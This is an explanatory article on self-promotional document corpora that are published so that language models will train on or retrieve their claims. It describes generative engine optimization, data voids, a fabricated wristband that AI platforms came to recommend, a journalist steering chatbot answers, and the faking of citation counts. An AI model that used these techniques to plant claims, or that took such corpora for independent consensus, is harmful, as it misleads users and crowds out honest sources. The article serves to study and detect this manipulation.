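# Self-promotional research corpora aimed at language model training and retrieval

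## What these corpora are and how they reach a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, get most of what they can state from online text. Developers train them on much of the web before release, and many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Publishers therefore have a reason to write for models as well as people, and some now write mainly for models. A self-promotional corpus is a group of documents that one interested party publishes largely so that language models will absorb or retrieve its claims. That party is the origin of the corpus. It may be a person, a firm or a network of accounts, and it counts as one origin however many pages, names or identifiers it uses.

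In an invented example, a management consultant coins the name "Marlow Ladder" for a five-step scale of how ready a company is for automation. Over one spring, the consultant deposits eleven short papers on the Ladder, uploads a dataset of 400 questions and answers that begins with "What is the Marlow Ladder?", and publishes a glossary page. Each paper cites the other ten, the dataset links to the papers, and the glossary links to both. Anyone who looks up the term in June finds thirteen documents that agree with each other, all written by the consultant.

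The eleven papers are preprints, research papers that authors make public before a journal has reviewed them or without involving a journal. Authors usually deposit preprints in a repository, an online archive that stores papers or datasets and gives each one a lasting page. Many deposits also carry a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the item even if its web address changes. A repository can issue a DOI without a journal, as the preprint archive arXiv did for Chen and colleagues' *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) through the registration agency DataCite. A document can be made to look scholarly just as easily. One search-marketing site offers its guides, including *AI Platforms Citations Patterns* (2026), as "standalone academic preprints" in arXiv's typographic style.

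### Where the boundaries lie

A self-promotional corpus differs in purpose from most self-published work, such as researchers' preprints, programmers' documentation and enthusiasts' blogs. Those writers would also be glad if a chatbot got their facts right. Outsiders can rarely tell the purpose, so they have to judge by how many documents there are for the amount they contain and how heavily the documents rely on one another. The distinction is blurry, but two papers and a website from the consultant would not have counted as a self-promotional corpus.

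The wider practice is generative engine optimization (GEO), a term introduced in *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023). It means shaping and placing content so that AI search retrieves, cites or repeats it. AI search systems retrieve web pages for a question and have a language model write an answer from them, usually with citations. GEO doesn't require a corpus; a hotel that rewrites one page so that ChatGPT gives the right check-in time is doing it. Google tells website owners in its guide that many of the "hacks" offered as GEO do nothing for its search. It does treat making separate pages for every variation of a query as spam when this is done primarily to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

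Labelled advertising is easier to distinguish from these corpora. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) investigation into the Chinese trade in AI answers, contrasts the marked "promotion link" on a conventional results page with promotion that blends into the sentences of an answer. Readers can see from a label whose interest an advertisement serves, but material from a self-promotional corpus reaches them unlabelled because the language model writes the sentence they see.

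The same investigation describes outright fabrication. A company entered a nonexistent smart wristband into a GEO system, which generated promotional articles and posted them online, and some AI platforms then recommended the wristband. Other sellers invented experts and presented them as doctors at leading hospitals. A former prosecutor told the newspaper that promotion crosses the legal line when it contains untrue information, including flattering untruths. The Marlow Ladder case need not cross that line. The consultant did coin the term, the scale does have five steps and may even be useful, and every sentence in the thirteen documents could be true. But it is doubtful whether thirteen documents prove much that one would not, or whether their scholarly form adds anything.

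State propaganda uses some of the same methods, but it serves a government's political ends and often hides its sponsor. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* draws a similar contrast between brands and political manipulators in general. New brands tend to look for a unique search term that they can own. The manipulators also built up material around new terms, but they wanted people to find a whole body of content, not to visit one website or credit them with creating the terms. By that test the Marlow Ladder belongs with the brands, since the consultant wants the credit.

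Both groups exploit what Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft Bing called data voids. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines these as search terms for which the available relevant data is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. A single page can dominate the results for such a term. A newly coined term starts out as a data void because only its author has written about it.

### The training route

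A document can reach a model during training or when the model gathers material for an answer. People who complain that someone has "poisoned" an AI often confuse the two. An engineer at a Chinese state research institute told Beijing Youth Daily that the first step is to establish at which of these stages the problem arose.

A model first learns from pretraining data, a large collection of text, before developers tune it as an assistant. Companies with commercial models disclose little about their pretraining data. The Allen Institute for AI discloses nearly everything about its open model Olmo 3, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give a figure for almost every step.

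They began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with a cutoff of December 31, 2024. They removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, pages with common spam phrases, and anything not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents.

The next step was to remove duplicates. Dropping exact copies cut the pool by 67%. Dropping near copies, such as one article on several domains with different headers, removed another 23% of the remainder, and a last pass deleted long passages that recurred across the collection. About 9.7 billion documents remained. *CuraWeb* (2026), a newer pipeline, started from a similar archive and went from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by dropping exact copies alone. Because these methods compare wording, they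 would probably remove ten copies if the consultant had posted one paper on eleven websites, but they treat eleven papers that make the same claim in different words as separate documents.

The remaining pages then get a quality score. For Olmo 3, the score came from a small classifier. Its positive examples were instruction data, chat transcripts and answers from a forum where people explain things simply, and its negative examples were ordinary web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, whether or not the explanation is correct, so a clear glossary entry on the Marlow Ladder might score well.

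The next step is mixing, where a data curator (whoever decides which documents enter a training set or search index, and with what weight) can repeat a page as well as drop it. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web text by 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. In their example, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and include the top 5% seven times. About one in 80 crawled documents contributed to the mix.

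The institute ran a separate crawler for academic papers, which started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDFs. The team discarded those in which spam or search-optimization keywords exceeded 0.4% of the words, along with duplicates, documents with sensitive personal data and other junk. The remaining PDFs supplied 13.6% of the training text, compared with 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks together. These shares don't measure how much a model learns from either source, but they do make a repository look like a sensible place to put a document that one wants crawled.

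Finally, the model is trained to predict the next fragment of text, over and over, and its internal numbers are adjusted after each batch. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, this took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. A document takes longer than that to have any effect, because collection stops well before release. The web data for Olmo 3 ended in December 2024, and the team's report is from December 2025. Commercial developers can move faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 as the end of the training data and June 9, 2026 as the release date, a gap of about five months.

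This is difficult to undo. What a finished model learned from the consultant's glossary is spread over billions of numbers, so there is no separate copy to delete. Taking the page off the web does not change existing models. The datasets also stay in use longer than the models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mix of four public sources, some of which are themselves mixtures of older collections. The developers relied on the earlier quality filters, added three light filters of their own, and did no further deduplication, so pages that two of the sources share can appear twice. A document that one curator admitted years ago can therefore enter new training sets without anyone reviewing it again.

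Being crawled does not guarantee that a document will influence a model, though. A manager at People's Daily Online told Beijing Youth Daily that crawling a page is different from trusting it, and that low-grade promotional articles may end up as noise. Thirteen documents among billions could well leave no usable trace, and only experiments with planted terms can show when such documents leave one.

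### The retrieval route

Retrieval lets a model use a corpus without being trained on it. Aggarwal and colleagues describe an AI search system as a function, f(q, P) → r, which takes a user's question q and personal information P and returns a response r. One model turns q into several simpler queries, a search engine returns a ranked set of sources for them, another model summarizes each source, and a final model writes r with citations. Real products vary, and the paper's own experiments leave out the summaries, but the steps happen in much the same order everywhere.

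The system usually rewrites the user's query and rarely searches for what the user typed. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025", a phrase the researcher never used. Google calls its version query fan-out. The search can draw only on pages that the operator's crawler can reach. OpenAI requires a site to admit its search crawler, and Google requires a page to be in its index and eligible to appear with a text snippet.

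Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet service to AI search engines through their APIs, thirteen times each. For each question, ChatGPT issued about four queries, consulted 26 pages and cited three. All 22,315 addresses it cited had appeared in its own search results. It cited 44% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th. The study used a small model and commercial questions, so the exact numbers will not apply to every product. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*, reports one industry count of 2.1 queries per ChatGPT prompt, about half the number Chen and Koudas found, and another of 15 sources per response, several times their three citations.

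When a user asks how to tell whether a company is ready for automation, the consultant's thirteen pages compete with thousands of others that could answer the question. But when a user asks "What is the Marlow Ladder?", every page that matches the phrase comes from the consultant, because nobody else uses it.

The whole cycle can take hours. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes spending 20 minutes on a web page that led ChatGPT and Google's AI to name him as the tech journalist who can eat the most hot dogs. The answers changed again after he edited the page. Retrieval effects are also short-lived. When Chen and Koudas ran the same questions twice in one day, the two sets of pages that ChatGPT cited overlapped by only 15%.

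A citation under an answer is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) distinguishes selection, in which a page is chosen as a source, from absorption, in which the page contributes language, evidence, structure or facts to the final text. The glossary page might be cited and contribute nothing, or it might supply the definition word for word.

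The two routes also affect each other. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT included a brand in its searches 67% of the time when the model already associated that brand with the question, and 11% of the time when it did not. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand the user had not mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand. These are correlations, and well-known brands differ from obscure ones in many other ways, but they suggest that what a model learns in training can affect what a later search finds. Retrieval can also influence training. The engineer in the Beijing Youth Daily investigation warns of a "synthetic consensus", in which AI-generated pages go online, later models retrieve them or train on them, and copies from one origin look like many sources in agreement.

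### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose the glossary states that companies on step four of the Marlow Ladder cut costs twice as fast as companies on step two. Checking that claim requires data about companies. If the consultant has such data, one paper that presents it is worth more than ten that repeat the result.

The corpus, whatever its size, cannot show whether other people accept or use the Ladder. That requires an independent source that has no stake in the claim and did not copy it from the original source, such as a firm that tried the scale and reported the results or a critic who thinks it is useless.

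The corpus is most useful as evidence of who proposed the Ladder. Its dated repository deposits are decent evidence that the consultant was using the name by April, though somebody else may have used it earlier. A chatbot that found only the thirteen documents can reasonably call the Ladder "a scale that a consultant proposed this year". Calling it "a widely used framework" would treat evidence of who proposed the Ladder as evidence that others use it.

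## Recognising a body of work written for language models

Outsiders usually have to infer that somebody is writing for language models. Two projects, Authorship Strategy and the Crimson Hexagonal Archive, explain at length what they do and why, so their pages are a good place to look for signs that might turn up elsewhere.

### Authorship Strategy

Authorship Strategy is advice on how to stay known as the author of an idea when people meet that idea through a chatbot. It exists as a code repository, a deposit with a DOI and a dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Shimomoto explains in *Authorship Strategy Knowledge Graph* that the Hugging Face copy is for training pipelines, crawlers and research tools that prioritise material from that site. The first version had only 28 entries and was about 20 kilobytes. Each entry defines a concept or describes a decision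 or a repository, and links it to others, forming what programmers call a knowledge graph.

The project's premise is that authors once gained by controlling copies of their work and now gain more when models absorb and repeat it. The risk is that models may repeat an idea without naming its author. Shimomoto expects ordinary wording to be lost when a model paraphrases it, but expects a coined term (a name an author invents for a concept or framework and that others rarely or never use) to survive and point back to whoever coined it. Even so, Shimomoto advises authors to "coin sparingly". A new term should name a new combination of existing concepts, have a one-sentence definition in existing vocabulary, and not already belong to someone else.

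Authors should then put the same work on several platforms, with each copy linking to the others. They should also record the links between deposits in each one's metadata (its structured description), where a machine can follow them without reading the text.

Shimomoto separates absorption in training from retrieval because training is slow and retrieval is fast. On this account, training favours a term that appears near its author's name on many platforms, while retrieval favours fresh pages and structured data. The project's test for training is whether a model with search switched off can identify the concept and who coined it. Its test for retrieval is whether a model with search switched on cites the author's pages and also names the author in the answer. The tests are sensible, but they measure whether a model repeats the project's account of itself, so a model could pass both even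 if the advice were useless.

Some of the 22 decisions in the project's catalogue record disappointments. Only about 0.1% of crawls by AI agents request an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide to a site written for models, and Shimomoto calls the file's effect on citations noise. The community that runs a database of authors and works judged the project's account promotional from its overall pattern of edits, banned it indefinitely and deleted all the project's entries. Shimomoto no longer uses such entries. For its main body of work, the project also doesn't count GitHub stars or page views as success, because people can buy stars and page views miss anyone who finds the work through a chatbot's answer. Both reasons are fair, but the policy discards two of the few numbers that could show a lack of outside interest. Hugging Face showed 166 downloads of the dataset in a month, but that figure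 doesn't separate people from crawlers.

shimo4228, in *shimo4228 Hub Knowledge Graph*, links Authorship Strategy to four sibling projects. Three of them concern AI agents, and the other compares Buddhist philosophy with theories from cognitive science. Each of the five has its own DOI and lists the other four as siblings, which makes 20 links without any outside party. The hub's description calls the graph canonical and tells AI agents to read it first. The graph also gives all five projects the type "ScholarlyArticle", including the one that it describes as a personal essay collection. A program that looked only at the type would file those essays with journal articles.

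### The Crimson Hexagonal Archive

The Crimson Hexagonal Archive is much bigger and stranger. It is a literary project that combines poems, critical editions, theory, datasets and technical specifications, and it attributes its work to twelve invented authors, following the Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa. Its main byline is Lee Sharks.

Sharks (2026), in *Protocols for Scientific Training-Layer Literature*, calls the genre "training-layer literature" and defines it as writing composed with the awareness that AI systems may read it and that its content may enter their training data, weights or retrieval collections. Sharks distinguishes six things that can happen to such a text. A developer may train a model on it, a search engine may index it, and a system may convert it into numbers for similarity search, retrieve it in response to a question, paraphrase it in an answer, or act on it as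 an agent. Sharks opens the document with a "machine-audience declaration" and ends by offering it for AI training corpora.

The archive grew quickly. *Crimson Hexagon / NH-OS DOI Registry* (Sharks, 2026) listed 91 documents with DOIs in January 2026. The archive had more than 480 by 12 April, according to *LEE SHARKS — Knowledge Graph and Metadata Packet for AI Indexing* (2026), and 760 by 9 June. That is four or five deposits a day from January to June, although some were older works, including a poetry book from 2014. *Loud Exclusion at Repository Scale* (Sharks, 2026) puts the total at about 870 works, more than 1,060 DOIs and 3.4 million words on 19 June, the day the repository Zenodo removed them. Three days later, *DataCite Metadata Backup* (Sharks, 2026) put the number of DOIs at 1,817. DOIs can outnumber works because one work can have a DOI for each version as well as one for the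 work as a whole.

Sharks also breaks the archive down by type to show that it belonged in a research repository. The breakdown ranges from at least five monographs to at least 50 theoretical papers, totalling roughly 184 works and 860,000 words, so it leaves out most of the archive. A few works came from other people, including a published writer and two musicians, under formal licences. But one person ran the account, so the archive still counts as one origin.

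Two of the archive's ideas matter for judging its documents. The first is that the connections between texts count for more than the prose quality of any single text. The second is that style may affect how models read. Sharks suspects that models handle scientific, legal and technical prose more easily than unconventional writing, and recommends those styles partly for that reason, though the document describes the effect as plausible but untested. Whether or not the effect is real, a scholarly tone in this archive is partly a choice about how machines will receive the text, so it is weak evidence of how the author did the research.

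Sharks does set limits on the genre. Authors may make a text easier for machines to read, but they may not falsify sources, simulate evidence, conceal authorship or try to override a model's instructions, and each work must name someone who takes responsibility for it. Sharks also admits that authors may end up writing for retrieval at the expense of truth. The rules are good, but an outsider can check some things, such as whether a cited source exists, much more easily than others.

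### The case for writing for models, and who pays

The simplest argument for writing for language models is that they will learn from somebody. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern tells people who stop writing that they are erasing their facts, values and preferences from future models. Gwern would pay to be in training data, and uploads heavily documented code so that models become more useful for the same kind of work. This argument for putting useful things where models can learn them doesn't depend on fame.

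Goedecke, a software engineer, is more interested in spreading ideas in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, and would be just as happy for people to get them from a chatbot as from the blog. Goedecke recommends writing more and keeping it outside paywalls, but not changing style, because there is little reason to think that an "AI-friendly" style works. The best example given is "glue work", a name for the coordination that holds engineering teams together. GPT-5 used the term at once when asked about such work. But the term came from a talk that many engineers went on to discuss, and Goedecke thinks models encounter far more discussion of a well-known piece than of the piece itself, which would mean that a writer gains most by saying something other people want to repeat.

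Some writers have errors to correct. The archive's metadata packet includes an instruction to AI systems not to confuse Sharks with a researcher who has a similar name. There was some reason to worry about mix-ups. Sharks (2026) reports that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, described the archive correctly for months, then on 22 March 2026 answered the same query with a description of Mary Lee, a 16-foot great white shark. Nobody else was likely to publish a correction for so small a project. But the archive's many deposits had not prevented the mistake, so it seems a weak argument for adding more.

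In *How to make your academic work visible to AI*, Vigneswaran (2026) warns that AI tools give a further advantage to work that is already cited, and advises researchers to make their own work easier to find. Unknown scholars can follow this advice without manipulating anyone.

In *Public Blog Posts Are Training Data*, the developer who blogs as kody-w goes furthest, openly writing posts partly so that future models will learn certain programming patterns. The posts name the patterns and link to one another, on the reasoning that a model that has seen five posts about a concept should know it far better than one that has seen a single post. kody-w argues that an article with 10,000 readers might influence 10,000 developers, while a model that absorbed it would influence everyone who used that model. This argument leaves out the difficulty of getting a model to absorb the article, since a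 crawled page may have no effect on the model.

kody-w's defence of the practice is that the posts are honest, and that silence would leave models to learn from big companies and content farms. 

That answers the charge of dishonesty well, but the charge of crowding others out less well. One clear post is enough to end the silence, so nobody has to choose between silence and a cluster of posts. The other four are there to make the idea more familiar to a model, and kody-w concedes that developers who don't publish get "priced out".

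If repetition works as kody-w expects, a model's familiarity with an idea depends partly on how much time its author had to write about it, which someone reading the model's answer cannot see. Five posts about a pattern by one developer may produce the same confident sentence as five posts by different developers who each tried it, although only the latter would be a reason to adopt it. This disadvantages people who do good work and write it up once, and misleads readers who take the sentence for common opinion. Volume can mislead even when every post is good, so Goedecke's warning against publishing "a high volume of garbage" covers only part of the problem.

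### Six signs and their innocent explanations

Such a body of work may use terms that nobody else uses. The archive's metadata packet defines more than 40 terms and lists four disciplines that the archive founded. A reader can check a term by searching for it and excluding every page from the same origin, including mirrors and pen names. A term without other users can be innocent, since every new term, including "glue work", is at first used only by whoever coined it. Vigneswaran gives academics the narrower advice not to invent a private label for a field that already has a name.

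The documents may also mainly cite each other. *Who Is Writing for the Machines?* (Sigil, 2026) surveys literature about, with and for AI, and calls the archive the most developed example of writing for AI "by an order of magnitude". Johannes Sigil is one of the archive's own personae. The survey discusses many outside poets, but cites the archive's deposits for the origin of the term "training-layer literature". Ordinary projects link to themselves too. Researchers build on their earlier papers, and *You Didn't Know GEO* (tw93, 2026) describes linking the llms.txt files of several personal sites so that a crawler that finds one can find the rest. Internal links are a concern when the central claims have no support without them.

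Another sign is that a body of work has many identifiers but few ideas, though this is probably the easiest sign to misread. The journal JCRT (2026) gave a DOI to every article in its archive, which is good archival practice. Copies on several platforms can also be innocent. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Hugging Face staff ask researchers to post their files on Hugging Face as well, because people struggle to find work scattered over Google Drive, Dropbox and Zenodo. A reader has to open a few of the documents and check whether the later ones contain anything new.

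Some documents contain definitions addressed to machines. Sigil's survey begins with a block of code that defines "training-layer literature" for software, and ends with a "retrieval note" that lists questions and the answers to give. Software companies also write for machines, because programmers now ask AI assistants how to use the companies' products. Chabot (2026) lists Anthropic, Cloudflare and NVIDIA among the firms that publish llms.txt files. Repositories can require machine-readable metadata too, as JCRT found when it prepared its articles for deposit. Instructions about what a model should conclude are less routine than descriptions of what a file contains.

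The word "canonical" needs similar care. A software project needs one official copy so that users don't install an old one, and Vigneswaran tells academics to keep "one clean, open version" of a paper. The hub for Authorship Strategy uses "canonical" in roughly this sense for a map of its own projects. Sigil's survey makes a bigger claim when it calls itself the "source document for the category", because the category is supposed to include other writers.

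The last sign is the lack of an outside test. The archive has collected evidence of its own reception, including 80 captures of Google's AI features in *AI Overview Capture Registry* (2026). These can show that Google repeated the archive's material on particular occasions, but the archive chose the queries, and repeating ideas does not test them. One outside mention, *External Reference and Public Measurement on the Zenodo GitHub Repository* (2026), is by someone else in a dispute with Zenodo and discusses the archive's way of measuring lost DOIs. Sharks had already used that person's case as an example, so the mention is weak evidence of independent interest. New work often has no outside test because nobody has had time to do one, and it isn't obvious how to test a poem.

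### Trying the list on a project and a laboratory

Authorship Strategy is a harder case than the archive, whose size alone would make most curators examine it more closely. For comparison, a hypothetical five-person laboratory studies how families return home after floods. In its first year it coins the term "return debt" for what a household owes by the time it gets back, and posts two preprints and a dataset. It follows the University of Edinburgh library's advice to use names consistently, get ORCID identifiers (permanent codes for individual researchers) and deposit work in a repository. It also follows Vigneswaran's advice to repeat the same core terms wherever it describes the work.

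| Sign | Authorship Strategy | The flood laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Terms only the origin uses | "Three-axis inversion" and others | "Return debt" |
| Circular citation | Five projects that all link to each other, plus more than 30 outside papers | Preprints and dataset that all link to each other, plus outside papers |
| Many identifiers for few ideas | Five main DOIs for five projects, plus versions and mirrors | Eight DOIs for one study |
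| Definitions addressed to machines | A knowledge graph and llms.txt files | Structured metadata with a definition of the term |
| Claims to be canonical | A "canonical" map of its own work | A page that names the official version of each preprint |
| No outside test | No outside evaluation in its knowledge graph | None yet |

The laboratory has eight DOIs because it revised each preprint once, and the repository issues one DOI per work and another for every version. Judged by DOI count, the laboratory looks worse than Authorship Strategy, which deliberately keeps version DOIs out of its author's ORCID record. Outside interest doesn't distinguish the two either. Ecosyste.ms' *agent-knowledge-cycle* (2026) recorded three stars and no forks (copies that other developers make to build on) for one of the sibling projects about six weeks after its creation. Plenty of respectable research code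 has no more at that age.

The remaining differences are of degree. Authorship Strategy has more text addressed to machines and a stated aim of getting models to absorb its terms. The laboratory has a dataset about flooded households, which a stranger could compare with other surveys. But Authorship Strategy also contains something to check. It cites a study of 730 AI citations which found that structured markup did not independently predict whether a page was cited, a result that is unfavourable to a project built around a knowledge graph. A curator who only counted signs would have no good reason to keep one and drop the other.

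The work would be easier to judge in three years. By then, other researchers may have measured return debt in another city or found that an older term covers it, and somebody may have compared following Authorship Strategy's advice with doing nothing. An origin can add or remove internal links, identifiers and the word "canonical" in an afternoon, whereas independent use and outside tests depend on other people. Those two signs therefore deserve most of the weight, although their absence also counts most heavily against anything new.

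The list is also biased because both projects behind it told the public what they were doing, and Sharks's rules even require a declaration. The consultant with the Marlow Ladder could delete the glossary, avoid the word "canonical" and never mention language models. The consultant would then show fewer signs than Authorship Strategy, with the same thirteen claims still in circulation. Both projects have also had entries deleted from shared databases. *The Archon's Hidden Name* (2025) recounts the archive's deletion from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited collection of structured facts. Moderators may have had good grounds each time, but if curators penalise the declaration itself, authors will learn to leave it out.

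## What a DOI, a citation count and a repository listing prove

By June, each of the consultant's eleven papers on the Marlow Ladder has a DOI, a repository page and ten citations, just as a paper from a university laboratory might. Anyone can check that these are real, but the consultant obtained them all without persuading anyone else that the Ladder is any good.

### What each mark certifies

A DOI shows that somebody registered a record and that the code should keep leading to it. According to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, anyone with a free account can create one on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo registers the code with DataCite immediately, so a paper can have a DOI before anyone except its author has opened it. The commitment to keep the code working covers the record, not the file. As Sharks explains, a repository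 that withdraws a document should still leave a "tombstone", a page that identifies the document and gives the reason for its absence.

Each record has a publication date, which the depositor enters, and a registration date, which DataCite's server adds and the depositor cannot change. The depositor may have a good reason to enter an old publication date, for instance when uploading a thesis from 2009. If somebody else claims to have coined "Marlow Ladder" in May, the consultant needs the registration date to show that the April deposits came first.

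A listing shows that a document passed the repository's moderation, which can mean very little. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues tried to upload papers by an invented author at an invented university to four sites. ResearchGate, a social network for academics, accepted them instantly. Authorea and OSF, which also host preprints, accepted them after two days, though Authorea deleted the account and its papers two weeks later. Only arXiv kept the author out, because it requires new users to have an email address from a credible research institution or an endorsement from an existing user.

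Zenodo states in its rules, *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, that it "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions" and leaves that to peer reviewers and expert communities.

A citation shows that one document mentions another. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* (2026) describes two purposes of citation, which are to credit the author of an idea and to let readers verify a claim. A citation count doesn't show whether the citations served either purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 50 papers that cited five researchers with very irregular citation records. Eighteen of the papers listed the researcher's work in the bibliography but never referred to it in the text, so none of their claims depended on it.

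### How papers can raise an h-index by citing each other

Evaluators often reduce a researcher's citations to a single number, the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. It is the largest number h for which h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 9, 6, 4, 2 and 0 citations has an h-index of 3, because three of the papers have at least three citations each but there aren't four with at least four.

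If this person uploads five more documents under another name, each citing all five papers, the counts become 14, 11, 9, 7 and 5, and the h-index rises to 5. Five more such documents would add 25 citations but leave the h-index at 5, because an h-index cannot exceed the number of papers.

Writing more papers removes that ceiling. If n papers all cite each other, each gets n − 1 citations, for a total of n(n − 1) and an h-index of n − 1. Without any outside readers, the consultant's eleven papers produce 110 citations and an h-index of 10, and 36 papers would produce 1,260 citations and an h-index of 35.

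Excluding self-citations reduces the consultant's figure to zero only because all eleven papers have the same byline. If twelve papers under other names each cite all twelve papers under one name, that name has 144 citations and an h-index of 12, with no apparent self-citations. The h-index doesn't show where citations come from, so a curator has to count them by origin.

### Testing the counts

Researchers have been testing citation metrics with fake papers since 2009. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, invented a researcher called Ike Antkare (a pun on "I can't care") and published the results in 2010. He told Polytechnique Insights, in *Scientific fraud analysis of a growing phenomenon*, that evaluators were then beginning to use the h-index and that the aim was to find the limits of the tools that calculated it.

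Antkare's 100 papers came from a modified version of SCIgen, a program that assembles nonsensical computer science papers from grammatical rules. Labbé (2018) recounts in *Trends in Gaming Indicators* that each paper cited all 100, including itself, plus a fake doctoral thesis that cited only genuine papers already in the index. For a few months, the ranking tool Scholarometer listed Antkare as the world's 21st most highly cited scientist, with Freud first and Einstein 36th. On a variant of the h-index that favors single-author papers, Antkare ranked sixth, ahead of every real computer scientist.

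That took some programming. In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) tested whether somebody with no technical skill could do the same. They copied text from their research group's website, ran it through Google Translate, and divided it into six documents by an invented author. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group, which should have added 774 citations. They posted the files on a University of Granada web page on 17 April 2012, and Google Scholar indexed them on 12 May.

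| Researcher | Citations before and after | h-index before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson-García | 4 → 29 | 1 → 4 |
| Torres-Salinas | 227 → 416 | 9 → 11 |
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 → 1,297 | 15 → 17 |

The totals include a few genuine citations from the same weeks. Delgado López-Cózar gained by far the most citations, but his h-index rose by only two points, because six more citations to a paper raise the index only if the paper was just below the threshold. Robinson-García had hardly any citations before, and his h-index rose from 1 to 4. The index is easiest to inflate for people with short records, and evaluators have the least other evidence about these people. The same six files would have moved one Spanish journal from 20th to 5th in Google's ranking of Spanish-language journals.

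In the later Ibrahim study, the team used ChatGPT to generate 20 papers on fake news and uploaded them to the sites that would accept them. Google Scholar gave their invented author 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and listed the author as the 36th most cited researcher on fake news. Twenty papers that all cite each other would produce that citation count and h-index. But some of the cited papers did not exist. The team had only listed them in bibliographies, and Google Scholar created entries for them and counted the citations.

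The team then bought 50 citations for the same author from a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The citations appeared in five papers, four of them in one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. In two of the five, the text didn't refer to anything in the bibliography. Buyers presumably expect somebody to look at their citation counts, and the team's survey of academics at ten leading universities suggests that people do. Most respondents consider citation counts when they assess candidates, and more than 60% of those who do get the counts mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 academics replied, so these percentages are rough.

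*Engineering the world's highest cited cat, Larry* (Richardson, 2024) was prompted by a similar advertisement. It describes a company whose clients had apparently bought between 50 and 500 citations each, many from gibberish papers attributed to names such as Pythagoras and Galileo. To show how easy this was, Richardson and a colleague generated twelve mathematics papers with a cat named Larry as the author, and another twelve that each cited all of Larry's. The work took about an hour. Two weeks later, Google Scholar showed 132 citations and an h-index of 11 for Larry. It had missed the citations to one paper, which would have brought the totals to 144 and 12. Larry still overtook a Siamese cat with 107 citations, whose owner had listed it as a co-author on a physics paper.

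All these authors uploaded their own files, but peer-reviewed venues often accepted such papers too. More than 100 SCIgen papers disappeared from the databases of the engineering publisher IEEE after researchers exposed them, and some came from conferences that claimed acceptance rates as low as 28%. Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, counted 243 nonsensical papers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and quietly removed 34, and were still distributing the other 197 without a warning. Some had edited bibliographies with references to real work, which suggests that somebody was using them to supply citations.

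### Invented authors in 2026

In these tests, the researchers knew who had written the fake papers. Cases reported in 2026 are harder to interpret because nobody has established who uploaded the papers.

The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, a Retraction Watch report, describes three researchers who found a reworded copy of their own preprint on SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier. The copy's six listed authors did not exist, and many of its references were unrelated to its subject. One conference paper that gained from such references had 91 citations. Only four came from papers published by two established computing societies, and most of the rest came from preprint servers. One of the three researchers opened the arXiv preprints that supposedly cited the conference paper and found that none did. SSRN has since removed all 15 fake preprints identified on its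 site.

The two researchers who gained most from the citations deny any involvement and say they asked for the papers' removal. This may well be true, since nobody needs permission to cite another person's work. One investigator pointed out that someone could use fake citations to discredit a colleague. A suspicious citation record is therefore a reason to disregard the count, but it doesn't show who is responsible for the citations.

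Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found a much larger batch by starting with language models. When asked to invent an expert, each model tends to use the same few names. Claude Sonnet 4 produced "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of 30 such requests. Real people also have that name, so a byline alone proves nothing. They therefore searched Zenodo for two journal titles that had appeared in papers by these "ghost" authors and got 1,661 records, six of which were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name.

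The other 1,655 papers listed journals that have no entry in Crossref, the registry most academic publishers use, and none of the papers linked to a publisher's own DOI. Their stated publication dates were from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite had registered 99% of their DOIs in March and April 2026, including 991 in March. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although the search had not included that name.

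Brzozowski and Chung treat the difference in dates as proof of deliberate backdating. People do deposit old papers, so the difference alone doesn't prove this, but it is hard to explain innocently when the journals have no publisher and the uploads arrive at about 25 a day for two months. Both journal titles have websites, but these display the registration number of a real Chinese journal, and their own DOIs don't resolve. The working DOIs from Zenodo made the false publication history more believable.

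The records had little effect on the rest of the literature, at least at first. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records, and they did not appear among the citations to the real papers they referenced. The study did not test whether any language model had learned from them.

### Which countermeasures worked

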